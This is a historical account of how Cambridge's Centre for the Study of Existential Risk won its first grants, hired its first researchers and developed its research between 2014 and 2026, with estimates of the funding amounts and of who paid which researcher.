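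Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, has a stronger claim to the credit. Musk was referring to the book when he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that news sites covering the remark named FHI and CSER as two of the few places studying the problem. In this case CSER benefited from attention that the book and Musk had created.

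When Beckstead asked about FHI's main achievements in April 2014, Ó hÉigeartaigh told him that FHI had raised awareness of AI risk in universities and companies, and that this had led to Russell's active involvement. He also said FHI had helped create the interest that led to the new centres at Cambridge and MIT. Ó hÉigeartaigh was working for both FHI and CSER at the time, which shows how hard it is to divide the credit between them.

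The best evidence of CSER's influence is probably an appeal from spring 2014, in which Hawking, Tegmark and Russell joined the Nobel prizewinner Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the risks of AI. Moss (2014) noted on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website that the first three were all on CSER's board. But they may have joined the board because they were already concerned about these risks. Tegmark had been an adviser from the beginning.

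AI was also improving quickly, independently of FHI and CSER. Machine learning was suddenly doing well at tasks such as recognising images, which made the old arguments about capable machines seem less remote.

Price's "partly" therefore seems fair, though CSER's part was probably small. The book, Russell's public statements and the advances in AI would very likely have happened without the centre. CSER contributed a Cambridge address and a list of names that journalists could cite, and it helped organise at least one important meeting. At the tenth-anniversary panel in 2021, Tallinn thought the field's reputation had greatly improved, helped "in part" by a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title.

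The suspicion of flakiness persisted. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist in a Cambridge laboratory, first heard the term "existential risk" at a lunchtime discussion series on responsible research, and later became one of CSER's earliest postdocs. During her first week, she recalled on the same panel, articles appeared about "supermen saving the world" and the top ten risks, while the discussions she heard inside the centre were much more rigorous. According to CSER, she worried that people would dismiss the centre as hype, as "flakey doom-mongering" or as a vanity project that gave Rees another way to publish books.

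The strategy partly caused her last worry. When a centre introduces itself through its famous supporters, it encourages people to write about them and to wonder whether it exists for their benefit. Sundaram thought that the field had become much more serious by 2021, and credited a wider range of methods and closer work with the scientists who develop the technologies. Two years later, Price (2023) was still arguing about the respectability of worries about AI, this time with the journal *Nature*, which had published an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday.

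## The grants that paid for research, 2014 to 2015

The founders wanted their subject to be respectable partly because respectable subjects attract research money. In April 2014, a few months after the European Research Council turned it down, CSER was preparing to ask "a major foundation" for £1.5 million. It expected an answer in November. A year later it was advertising for researchers, and by late 2015 it held four research grants.

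Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists all four grants with rounded sums, without naming the funders. It probably dates from the second half of 2015, because it includes a grant that Oxford announced in July and leaves out a much larger award that Cambridge announced in December.

### Where the £1.5 million application went

The major foundation was probably the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), one of several charities created by the investor John Templeton. Beckstead does not name the foundation in his notes, and CSER does not seem to have confirmed it later, so the identification depends on how well the sums and dates match.

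The grant matches the application fairly well. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) gave CSER $2,744,668, only about 9 per cent more than £1.5 million at the April 2014 rate of about $1.68 to the pound. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's newsletter, *Philosophy at Cambridge*, reported in May 2015 that Price had "major Templeton funding" for the centre, six months after CSER had expected its answer. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also described a three-year "pilot phase" costing £1.5 million to £2 million. The grant also lasted three years, and *A Science of Global Risk*, TWCF's page for a later grant, calls the earlier work a "pilot project".

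None of this is conclusive. CSER was exploring several other possibilities in 2014, and it could have sent the £1.5 million plan to another foundation, been turned down, and then sent a revised version to TWCF. The Leverhulme Trust, a large British funder that had recently supported FHI, is a less likely candidate. It did not open its competition for very large research centres until January 2015, and in 2016 its awards for building a research team were worth at most £1 million.

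At least one smaller application failed in 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh and a prospective postdoc had proposed to study the extreme risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles, along with the social and political problems. CSER had people who could advise on the politics but nobody who could supervise the climate modelling, so the postdoc would have spent part of the time with a specialist's group in Germany.

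### Managing Extreme Technological Risk

TWCF's grant was the largest of the four. The foundation's record of it, which accompanies Sergay's article, lists Price as director and gives the dates as 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. At the exchange rate of autumn 2015, about $1.53 to the pound, the grant was worth £1.8 million. Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV gives the same figure, so that figure appears to cover only TWCF's money.

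The project was about how to study and manage extreme technological risks. The researchers would start with a rough model of what this requires, try out parts of it, and revise it according to what worked. They would write scientific papers and recommend good practice. Price had something similar in mind when he told Hebden that CSER's overall goal was "to write a manual, metaphorically speaking" for dealing with such risks.

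In autumn 2015 CSER advertised for three researchers and a project manager to work on the project, which TWCF funded. One researcher would examine how to evaluate extreme risks, including what to do about very small probabilities of very large losses. Another would study how to encourage responsible innovation. The third would ask whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing such risks, as Price had argued publicly since 2012, and whether "tweaking" scientific practice would help.

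At FHI's higher rate of £77,000 a year, four people would cost £924,000 over three years. That would leave about half the grant for other costs, such as senior academics' time, workshops and travel. Cambridge's rates may have been different.

### Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk

This project was worth about £0.8 million and paid for CSER's first round of recruitment. CSER's April 2015 job advertisement, *Postdoctoral researcher*, describes it as a two-year project with up to four postdocs, starting that autumn. It was closely related to the TWCF project because both were meant to produce general methods rather than studies of one technology.

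The advertised subprojects were on three subjects:

- the ethics of extreme technological risk, with Partha Dasgupta, including a better version of cost-benefit analysis
- horizon-scanning, meaning the systematic search for early signs of danger, with the conservation scientist William Sutherland
- responsible innovation, with Rees and Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy

Four postdocs would have cost between £440,000 and £616,000 over two years at FHI's rates, so the sum looks about right for the plan.

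The funders are much harder to identify. The CV lists only "combined funding sources". Hebden wrote in April 2015 that grants and individual donors had together provided enough for three postdocs. This must refer at least partly to this project. The donor who promised in 2014 to give £50,000 a year is an obvious candidate, because CSER wanted that money for a postdoc. Over three years the pledge would come to £150,000, less than a fifth of the total.

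In *Fundraising Success*, a later notice about funding for 2019 to 2024, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked many supporters, including the Hauser-Raspe Foundation and the Blavatnik Family Foundation. CSER was already running a Blavatnik lecture series by summer 2016. Either foundation could have contributed to the £0.8 million, but the notice does not link any donor to a particular 2015 project.

### The global environment

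The smallest grant, about £0.3 million, was for "Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment". CSER's *Extreme Risks and the Global Environment*, a later description of this line of work, covers species loss, ecosystem collapse and how large investors could respond to environmental danger. It also mentions a 2014 workshop at the Vatican, which CSER credits with influencing the Pope's encyclical on climate change. The workshop took place before CSER had a research team, so it is better evidence of the connections of CSER's advisers than of what the grant paid for.

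The funder may have been the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which is also on Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes's list of supporters, but the only reason to prefer it is that its name fits the subject. The money was enough to pay one postdoc for three years at FHI's higher rate, with about £70,000 left over.

### The AI centre shared with Oxford

The fourth grant came from the Future of Life Institute, which had run the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. After the conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grant programme to keep AI safe and beneficial. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), nearly 300 applicants applied in the first round, and on 1 July the institute awarded almost $7 million. FHI and CSER together received £1 million, the largest grant of the round and more than a fifth of the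 money. Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded the grant.

The two groups would set up a joint centre for AI policy, later known as the Strategic AI Research Centre. In their application, quoted in CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), they promised to study the strategic consequences of AI systems that "exceed human capabilities in most domains of interest" and the policies that could best reduce the risks.

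Neither university published how they would divide the money. Oxford probably received more, since its announcement was mainly about FHI, which it expected to become the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. Bostrom also said the grant would let Oxford expand.

Academic reviewers assessed the applications, and two of the few groups already working on the subject were likely winners. But Musk was on CSER's advisory board, and Tallinn had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, so the award is weak evidence of how outsiders saw CSER.

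### Adding up the money

| Project | Funder | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | TWCF | $2,744,668 (about £1.8 million) | October 2015 to September 2018 |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | Several grants and donors, identities unclear | About £0.8 million | Two years from autumn 2015 |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | Unclear | About £0.3 million | Unclear |
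| Joint AI policy centre | Future of Life Institute, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | About £1 million, shared with Oxford | Announced July 2015 |

The first three grants come to about £2.9 million. Cambridge's share of the AI grant would bring CSER's total to between £2.9 million and £3.9 million, probably nearer the lower figure. These totals leave out the £50,000 a year promised in 2014, which may already be part of the £0.8 million. On his CV, Ó hÉigeartaigh reports successful applications worth more than £6 million since January 2013, but he was raising money for Oxford for much of that time.

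The grants fell between CSER's two larger plans of April 2014, one for £1.5 million to £2 million and the other for about £5 million. Yet in autumn 2015 CSER was aiming to have nine or ten postdocs by the following year, slightly more than the eight or nine in the £5 million plan.

CSER could afford the postdocs mainly because it would employ them for a shorter time. The £5 million plan was based on the rejected European project, which would have run for five years. At FHI's higher rate, nine postdocs cost about £3.5 million for five years but £2.1 million for three. The larger plan also had a full-time director, while CSER had half of Price's time and he kept his chair in the philosophy faculty. So CSER had nearly the team it had hoped to build with European money, but it would have to find new funding two years sooner.

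### How a small gift can help win a large grant

Some funders offer matched funding, which means they pay only part of a project's cost and require the applicant to find the rest. This lets the funder support more work with the same money, and the applicant has to show that somebody else is willing to pay.

The Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity that gets most of its unrestricted income from Trinity College, both required matching funds and provided them when other funders asked for them. Its *Annual Report* for 2014–15 explains that a department receiving one of its research grants normally had to raise at least the same amount from outside Cambridge. The Leverhulme Trust paid half the salary of its Early Career Fellows, and the Newton Trust promised the other half for Cambridge's strongest applicants. In 2015 Cambridge won 17 of these fellowships, compared with four or five a year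 before 2012. The Newton Trust thought its promise had helped a great deal, though the competition itself may also have changed.

CSER hoped for a similar arrangement with the foundation that had shown interest in April 2014. The foundation usually paid half the cost of a project. If it matched the promised £50,000 a year, CSER would have £100,000 a year, enough for a postdoc and about £30,000 of other expenses. A small gift could therefore improve CSER's chances of winning a larger grant.

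Matched funding has drawbacks. A centre has to keep its share available while it waits for a decision, but CSER needed its early donations to pay its manager. If the matching money never arrives, the grant is lost. The Newton Trust gave this as one reason departments did not take up all the money it awarded. A donor may also wonder how much difference a gift makes if the foundation would have found another partner anyway.

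It is unclear whether matching funds helped CSER win any of the 2015 grants. The £0.8 million project had several funders, who may have agreed to share the cost, but CSER may instead have combined separate gifts. The Newton Trust was probably not one of the funders, since its list of research grants for July 2014 to June 2015 includes none for CSER. The early gifts certainly helped in another way, because CSER used some of them to pay for writing grant applications.

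CSER continued to use the method. In its summer 2016 *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), CSER asked for unrestricted donations, partly so that it could commit "leverage" funds to future applications. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists £668,145 over five years for CSER salaries, and CSER found matching money from philanthropists and foundations.

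### What the grant terms did to the centre

CSER had more freedom in its first round of recruitment than in its second. In April 2015 Leplen, a LessWrong reader, complained that the advertisement was so broad that nobody could tell whom CSER wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that some of the money was tied to particular subprojects, but that CSER was "in the lucky position" of also having less restricted money, so it could invite people to propose ideas it had not considered. He warned that later rounds would probably be much narrower.

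Only one of the three people CSER hired in the first round took a subproject from the advertised list, the one on horizon-scanning. CSER had used its flexible money to hire good applicants even when their work fell outside the list. The ethics and responsible innovation subjects reappeared that autumn among the TWCF posts, which CSER had to fill with people suited to those exact jobs. TWCF's grant then paid for much of the advertised work that the first hires had not taken up.

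The grants were also weighted towards philosophy and social science. In its 2016 update, CSER attributed this partly to its early reputation, leadership and opportunities. Its academic director was a philosopher and its host was a humanities centre, so it could make its most convincing applications in those fields. Philosophers are a reasonable choice for a project about how to evaluate risks, but Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Leplen that the field obviously needed computer scientists, epidemiologists and climate modellers too. CSER planned to draw much of that knowledge from other departments.

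One paper from the TWCF project is about whether people can meaningfully assign a probability to an action while they are still deciding whether to take it, a question in decision theory that few readers would connect with human extinction. Others are closer to the founders' original worries, including a survey of developments in biological engineering and a review of methods for estimating existential risks. In 2016 CSER wanted its next grants to pay for more scientists and technologists.

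A more immediate problem was that most of the grants did not let CSER hire people for management, communications or fundraising. TWCF's grant was a partial exception because it paid for the project manager, which Ó hÉigeartaigh called the centre's "biggest bottleneck". Even so, by summer 2016 CSER had eight researchers and was about to look for an administrator and another project manager.

Ó hÉigeartaigh did much of the missing work himself. In June 2015 he apologised to rejected applicants because he had too little help to give them all feedback. The apology appeared in the comments under *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (2015), a notice he had posted as "Sean OH" with a colleague named Ryan. A year later he apologised to effective altruists for hardly communicating with them. He had wanted to hire an assistant in 2014, when CSER had almost no money. Now it had nearly £3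 million but still could not spend most of it on that kind of job.

The grants' end date made the shortage worse. CSER's overall funding would run out in September 2018, and TWCF's three years began before most of the staff arrived. A researcher who started in January 2016, the earliest date in the autumn advertisement, would have at most two years and nine months on that grant, and one who started in September 2016 would have about two years. By then CSER had committed all its grant money, and its main long-term aim was to find funding for after 2018. It needed fundraisers for this, but they were among the staff its grants mostly excluded.

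### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In January 2015 the Leverhulme Trust announced a competition for new research centres, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years (*Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015*). The trust asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh developed a proposal at CSER for a centre on the future of AI, and Cambridge announced in December that it had won the full £10 million.

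The Leverhulme Trust (2016) chose four centres in this first competition. The other three were for forensic science at Dundee, designing new materials at Liverpool and reducing climate change at Sheffield. Four years after the taxi ride in Copenhagen, a large and conventional British funder was treating the long-term effects of AI as comparable to these subjects.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, explained that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence would be separate from CSER. It would work closely with CSER and CRASSH would support it, but its £10 million does not belong in CSER's total. Price would direct it, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning, as his deputy. Bostrom at Oxford, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London would lead its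 branches. Bostrom and Russell were already on CSER's board, and Shanahan had spoken in its seminar series that February.

The new centre also had a broader scope than CSER's work on AI, which was mostly about catastrophe and superintelligence. It would study autonomous weapons and other near-term problems, different kinds of intelligence, and both the opportunities and the dangers of AI. This probably made the proposal easier to fund, because a trust could support it without accepting that AI might cause human extinction. Researchers could similarly sign the Puerto Rico letter without predicting disaster.

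The Leverhulme grant of £10 million over ten years came to £1 million a year, shared among four universities. CSER's two largest grants together provided about the same each year while both were running. The advantage of the Leverhulme money was that it would last longer. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped it would help make the field one where talented people could expect "lasting careers", which a two- or three-year grant could hardly do.

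In 2016 CSER called the new Leverhulme centre a major side project that it had "spun off". Much of the hiring for technical AI safety, which CSER's own grants had not covered well, would now happen there. The new centre planned to open in October 2016 and to have its first researchers at work in April 2017, when CSER's funding would have about eighteen months left.

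## The first researchers and their projects, 2015 to 2016

In April 2015, with part of its grant money secured, CSER began looking for researchers. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong readers that the centre could now move on to "full research operations". It would hire up to four full-time postdocs immediately and more in the autumn.

A philosophy jobs site carried the advertisement from 6 April, and applications closed on 24 April. Applicants had to send a CV, the names of two referees, a writing sample of up to 5,000 words and a research proposal of up to 1,500 words. Postdocs usually join a project that a professor has already designed. CSER had three such projects, which it called "shovel-ready", but it would also consider other ideas. It said it would choose mainly by how well the candidates and their proposals suited its broad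 aims.

The postdocs' job was large for a two-year project. They would write papers for leading journals, produce reports for governments and companies, write for the public and organise workshops. CSER could hire almost no fundraising staff, so it also expected them to "lead and collaborate on further funding applications".

Ó hÉigeartaigh asked readers to pass the advertisement on to researchers in disciplines where existential risk was little known. He thought these disciplines were missing from the field partly because its founders had mostly recruited people like themselves. He called this a "founder effect", a term from genetics, his former subject, for the way a small founding group passes on its peculiarities to a whole population.

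### The three ready-made projects

The first project, with the economist Partha Dasgupta, was on the ethics and evaluation of extreme technological risk. The postdoc would study the limits of standard cost-benefit analysis, develop a version better suited to extreme risks, and work out how important reducing those risks was compared with other global priorities.

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's expected costs and benefits, usually measured in money. It works tolerably well for a flood barrier, because engineers have records of past floods and most of the people who benefit are already alive. Several parts of the method are difficult to apply to extreme risks.

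One is discounting. Economists usually count a future benefit for less than a present one. At a discount rate *r*, a loss *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its size. Suppose a disaster 200 years from now would kill seven billion people. If an economist discounted the deaths themselves at 3 per cent a year, they would count as about 19 million deaths today, and at 1 per cent as about 957 million. A common reason for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good, but this is a poor reason to count their deaths for less.

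Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Imagine a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a future in which ten million billion people would live. On average it would save ten million lives, more than a project certain to save a million. But if the chance is really one in a trillion, the average falls to 10,000 lives, far fewer than the certain project would save. Nobody has records that could show which probability is right.

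Anyone using the method must also decide whether to count possible future people, whose lives make up most of the loss in an extinction. In its autumn advertisement, CSER listed this question along with the small probabilities and the problem of how to act when unsure which moral view is correct.

The project was harder than fixing a technical problem in an economic method. An improved method could give separate answers for different discount rates and moral views, which would be more honest than a single figure but might not produce the clear ranking of global priorities that CSER also wanted.

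The second project, with Sutherland, was on horizon-scanning. The postdoc would improve the available methods and find out how far extreme technological risks differ from the problems people already used those methods for.

Rees and Doubleday were the senior partners for the third project, on responsible innovation. They wanted to know how to make the people developing powerful technologies more aware of risk without discouraging innovation. By the autumn CSER had added two more specific questions: what could be learned from the history of regulating earlier technologies, and which kinds of regulation would help.

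### A prospective applicant's doubts

CSER wanted a doctorate "in a relevant field". Leplen, the LessWrong reader who had found the advertisement too broad, couldn't see what CSER's senior partners had in common, since they were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography. Leplen wondered which department covered "All the things that might possibly go wrong that would make us all die".

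Price replied through Ó hÉigeartaigh, since he had no LessWrong account. The three shared an interest in applying their expertise to extreme risks from new technologies. Price did not want to list acceptable fields because some applicants would have ideas CSER had not thought of. This was a fair answer for someone who already had an idea, but it was of little use to someone who wanted to know whether CSER would consider their field, such as chemistry. Ó hÉigeartaigh was more helpful, naming about a dozen disciplines, from epidemiology to international relations.

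Leplen also asked which journals would publish the work. The centre had not published anything yet, but Price expected the postdocs to publish mainly in the journals of their home fields, where their papers would make other specialists aware of the risks, and to publish some joint papers in less obvious places.

Supervision was a harder problem. Leplen thought the ready-made projects were straightforward, because an applicant could read half a dozen abstracts by the professor in charge and know what to expect. Applicants without such a project might end up assisting on other people's projects, be given a mentor from outside, or have to develop a new line of research alone. Applicants to an older centre could use its past publications to guess which of these to expect.

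Ryan, who was helping CSER informally, suggested looking at its Cambridge advisers to see which subjects it could supervise. He mentioned that Price was interested in applying decision theory to AI safety and might be able to supervise work on that. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to make arrangements case by case, so a computer scientist, for example, might divide the week between CSER and a technical AI group. He accepted that if CSER could not support someone properly, that might be a good reason not to hire them.

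These were sensible plans, but no postdoc had yet tested them. Ó hÉigeartaigh's one worked example, the sulphate project with a German climate group, had never started because the funder turned it down. He also expected most of that year's hires to fit a ready-made project, where supervision would be easy, but only one of the three hired in the first round did.

The replies were weakest on careers. Leplen asked what jobs the postdocs would get when the project ended two years later. Price expected most of them to have distinguished careers in their home fields, with a few more specialised jobs as the subject grew. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that he didn't think working at FHI had ever harmed anyone's prospects. But FHI had existed for only ten years and Price had no former CSER postdocs to point to, so applicants had to take these assurances largely on trust.

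Leplen's last complaint was that applicants had to spend time writing a proposal and finding a suitable writing sample when CSER might not understand why they had applied. Ó hÉigeartaigh offered to read a third or half of a page from anyone with this worry and say whether a full application was worthwhile. In a grateful reply, Leplen said the position now sounded "much more attractive" and mentioned an application.

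### Avin, Liu and Wintle

CSER filled three of the four possible posts. Shahar Avin arrived from Google in September 2015, by which time the centre had spent two and a half years applying for grants. According to CRASSH, he had also worked as a software engineer at start-ups in Israel and Cambridge. His Cambridge doctorate was in the history and philosophy of science, with a thesis on how to distribute public money rationally among research projects.

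Yang Liu came from Columbia University about a month later, probably in October. His background was in mathematical logic and decision theory, the study of rational choice, and he would work on decision theory problems relevant to advanced AI. CSER also hoped he would connect the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with academics who had relevant skills, the opening Ryan had suggested in April.

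Bonnie Wintle was due to arrive in February 2016 to lead the horizon-scanning work with Sutherland's group. She came from a centre for biosecurity risk analysis that regularly deals with governments' concerns about pests and diseases. She had previously worked on automated horizon-scanning tools, funded by an American intelligence research agency, and on the Good Judgement Project, a large study of how to forecast world events.

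According to CSER's *About us*, the centre's first "postdoctoral researchers" started in September, but according to the announcement from that autumn, only Avin started that month. The announcement is the better guide because it is the earlier document.

Liu and Wintle had obvious senior colleagues in Price and Sutherland. Avin was closer to the case Leplen had worried about, because when CSER announced his arrival he was still working out several possible projects and planned to choose one after visiting FHI. He eventually led a project to classify global catastrophes. An introductory note in the 2024 reprint of Avin, Wintle and colleagues' 2018 paper, *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, credits it with providing a framework for much of CSER's later research.

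Avin and his colleagues sorted each possible catastrophe by the vital system it would damage, how the harm would spread around the world, and the human failures that would stop people from preventing or limiting it. A nuclear war, an asteroid and a huge volcanic eruption have different causes, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Preparing to produce food without sunlight would help against all three, while disarmament would help only against nuclear war.

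This partly reversed one of the founders' decisions. Price had set natural risks aside because they were not "our fault", but that distinction matters much less for surviving disasters than for preventing them at their source, because people need food whatever has darkened the sky. The paper's six contributors included a lawyer, a zoologist and an astronomer, and it appeared in *Futures*, which was not an obvious journal for any of them. Liu and Price, by contrast, had sent a paper to the philosophy journal *Synthese* by summer 2016, as Price had told Leplen to expect.

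### What the horizon-scanners found

Wintle and Sutherland took part in a scan of biological engineering, published in 2017 as *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. The participants proposed issues, scored and discussed them, and repeatedly dropped those with low scores until 20 remained. These included yeast that makes opiates, new ways to grow replacement organs, and the possibility of someone tampering with digital DNA sequences so that a laboratory unknowingly made a harmful organism.

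The typical correlation between two participants' first rankings was only 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The paper describes the overall agreement as substantial and statistically significant. The significance test shows that the agreement was not just chance, but it was still weak, and another panel could easily have chosen a rather different 20. All the participants worked in Britain or the United States, and the group recommended including people from elsewhere, particularly China.

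A bigger limitation for CSER was that the group left out issues that were already widely discussed or seemed too improbable. For example, it excluded as too familiar the extreme risk from a small group with malicious intent, which had worried Rees for more than a decade. The participants said their 20 issues were not necessarily the most important ones. Horizon-scanning can draw attention to neglected developments, but a centre for extreme risks needs another method to decide which of them could become catastrophes.

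### The second round

In autumn 2015 CSER advertised the four posts on the TWCF project, with a deadline of midday on 12 November and a start in January 2016 or soon after. This time it set a subject for each of the three researchers instead of inviting applicants to design their own projects. The project manager would coordinate the research, explain it to funders and officials, and help raise money.

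CSER expected to hire mainly from universities because it was building its "academic brand within a traditional university". It would consider people from think tanks, government or industry if they had equivalent expertise. CSER still cared about respectability, and usually took a doctorate as evidence of it. Grant money now also paid for half of Price's time as Academic Director.

The announcements do not specify which of the four posts each successful applicant filled, but the researchers' work makes most of the matches fairly clear. Simon Beard studied population ethics and alternatives to cost-benefit analysis with Dasgupta, so the ethics project finally had a researcher. Adrian Currie worked on the culture of science. Catherine Rhodes combined academic project management with research on biological risk. Julius Weitzdörfer, who worked on law and governance, may have filled the responsible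 innovation post, though Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rees were also working on that subject.

Currie was paid to research a subject Price had raised earlier, scientists' fear for their reputations. CRASSH's *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie* describes the project as a study of how scientific culture affects people's ability to understand, predict and reduce improbable but very damaging events. CSER had advertised the project with the "hypothesis" that this culture was in some ways badly suited to the task, so Currie was free to conclude that Price was wrong.

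### Which grant paid for whom

Avin, Liu and Wintle had all applied for jobs on the £0.8 million project, but it is not certain who paid them. TWCF's project officially began on 1 October 2015, according to the foundation's grant record. Avin had already started work by then, so his first weeks of salary almost certainly came from other money. CRASSH's *Yang Liu*, which is undated, credits TWCF with supporting Liu's work. He may have been on that grant from the beginning, since he arrived at about the time it started, or moved to it when the two-year project ended.

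CRASSH names no funder for Avin. The classification paper acknowledges a TWCF grant, which could mean that the grant later paid Avin or only that it paid some of the other contributors. CRASSH does name TWCF as the supporter of Currie's work, and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, names it as the supporter of Price's in a profile of him.

| Researcher | Arrival | Work in summer 2016 | Likely source of pay |
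|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | September 2015 | Classifying global catastrophes | The £0.8 million project at first, then unclear |
| Yang Liu | Probably October 2015 | Decision theory for advanced AI | TWCF, at least for part of the time |
| Bonnie Wintle | Due February 2016 | Horizon-scanning | Probably the £0.8 million project |
| Catherine Rhodes | By August 2016 | Biological risk and project management | Probably TWCF |
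| Simon Beard | By August 2016 | Population ethics and cost-benefit analysis | Probably TWCF |
| Adrian Currie | By August 2016 | The culture of science | TWCF |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | By August 2016 | Law and governance | Unclear, possibly TWCF |

CSER reported in its summer update that it had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. The table lists only seven. The eighth was probably Tatsuya Amano, who was due to start work on environmental risk in September 2016. It was probably not Price or Ó hÉigeartaigh, because counting either would have made the starting figure at least two. CSER was also about to interview for a postdoc on biological risk. Filling that post would bring it to nine postdocs, the lower end of its target.

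None of the seven had come to CSER as a climate modeller, an epidemiologist or an AI researcher, although Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Leplen that the field needed such people. Avin, who had spent years as a software engineer, came closest to having a technical background in computing. To fill the gaps, CSER worked with Cambridge's machine learning group, the university's synthetic biologists and others, and invited AI researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike to speak.

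### The researchers and the centre by 2026

The later careers of the first three researchers support Price's optimism. Liu stayed at Cambridge, mostly in philosophy and at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, until he became a research assistant professor in Hong Kong in September 2022, according to the HKUST Jockey Club Institute for Advanced Study's *Dr. LIU Yang*. *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, by Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, shows that Wintle moved to the University of Melbourne and kept working with Sutherland. Avin's career was more specialised. He became a senior research associate at CSER and a lead writer of two reports on AI, published in 2018 and 2020, according to the University of Cambridge's *Shahar Avin*.

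Of the second group, Rhodes succeeded Ó hÉigeartaigh as Executive Director, and Weitzdörfer was at a German university by 2023. CSaP's undated staff list, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, still lists Beard as a programme manager, and Rhodes and Ó hÉigeartaigh as research affiliates. Avin is not on the list, so he may have left before it was compiled.

CSER is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023. The Leverhulme centre that Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had planned at CSER is another, according to the institute's *About* page.

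The centre's position in the university is still not entirely secure. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023, in a five-year post partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, but left for a job at Columbia about a year and a half later. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor an initial term of one year, shorter than the project for which the centre had hired its first postdocs. The post might become permanent if a new master's degree in global risk succeeded, and part of the job was to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, took over in March 2025, and the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* shows that she was still director in May 2026.
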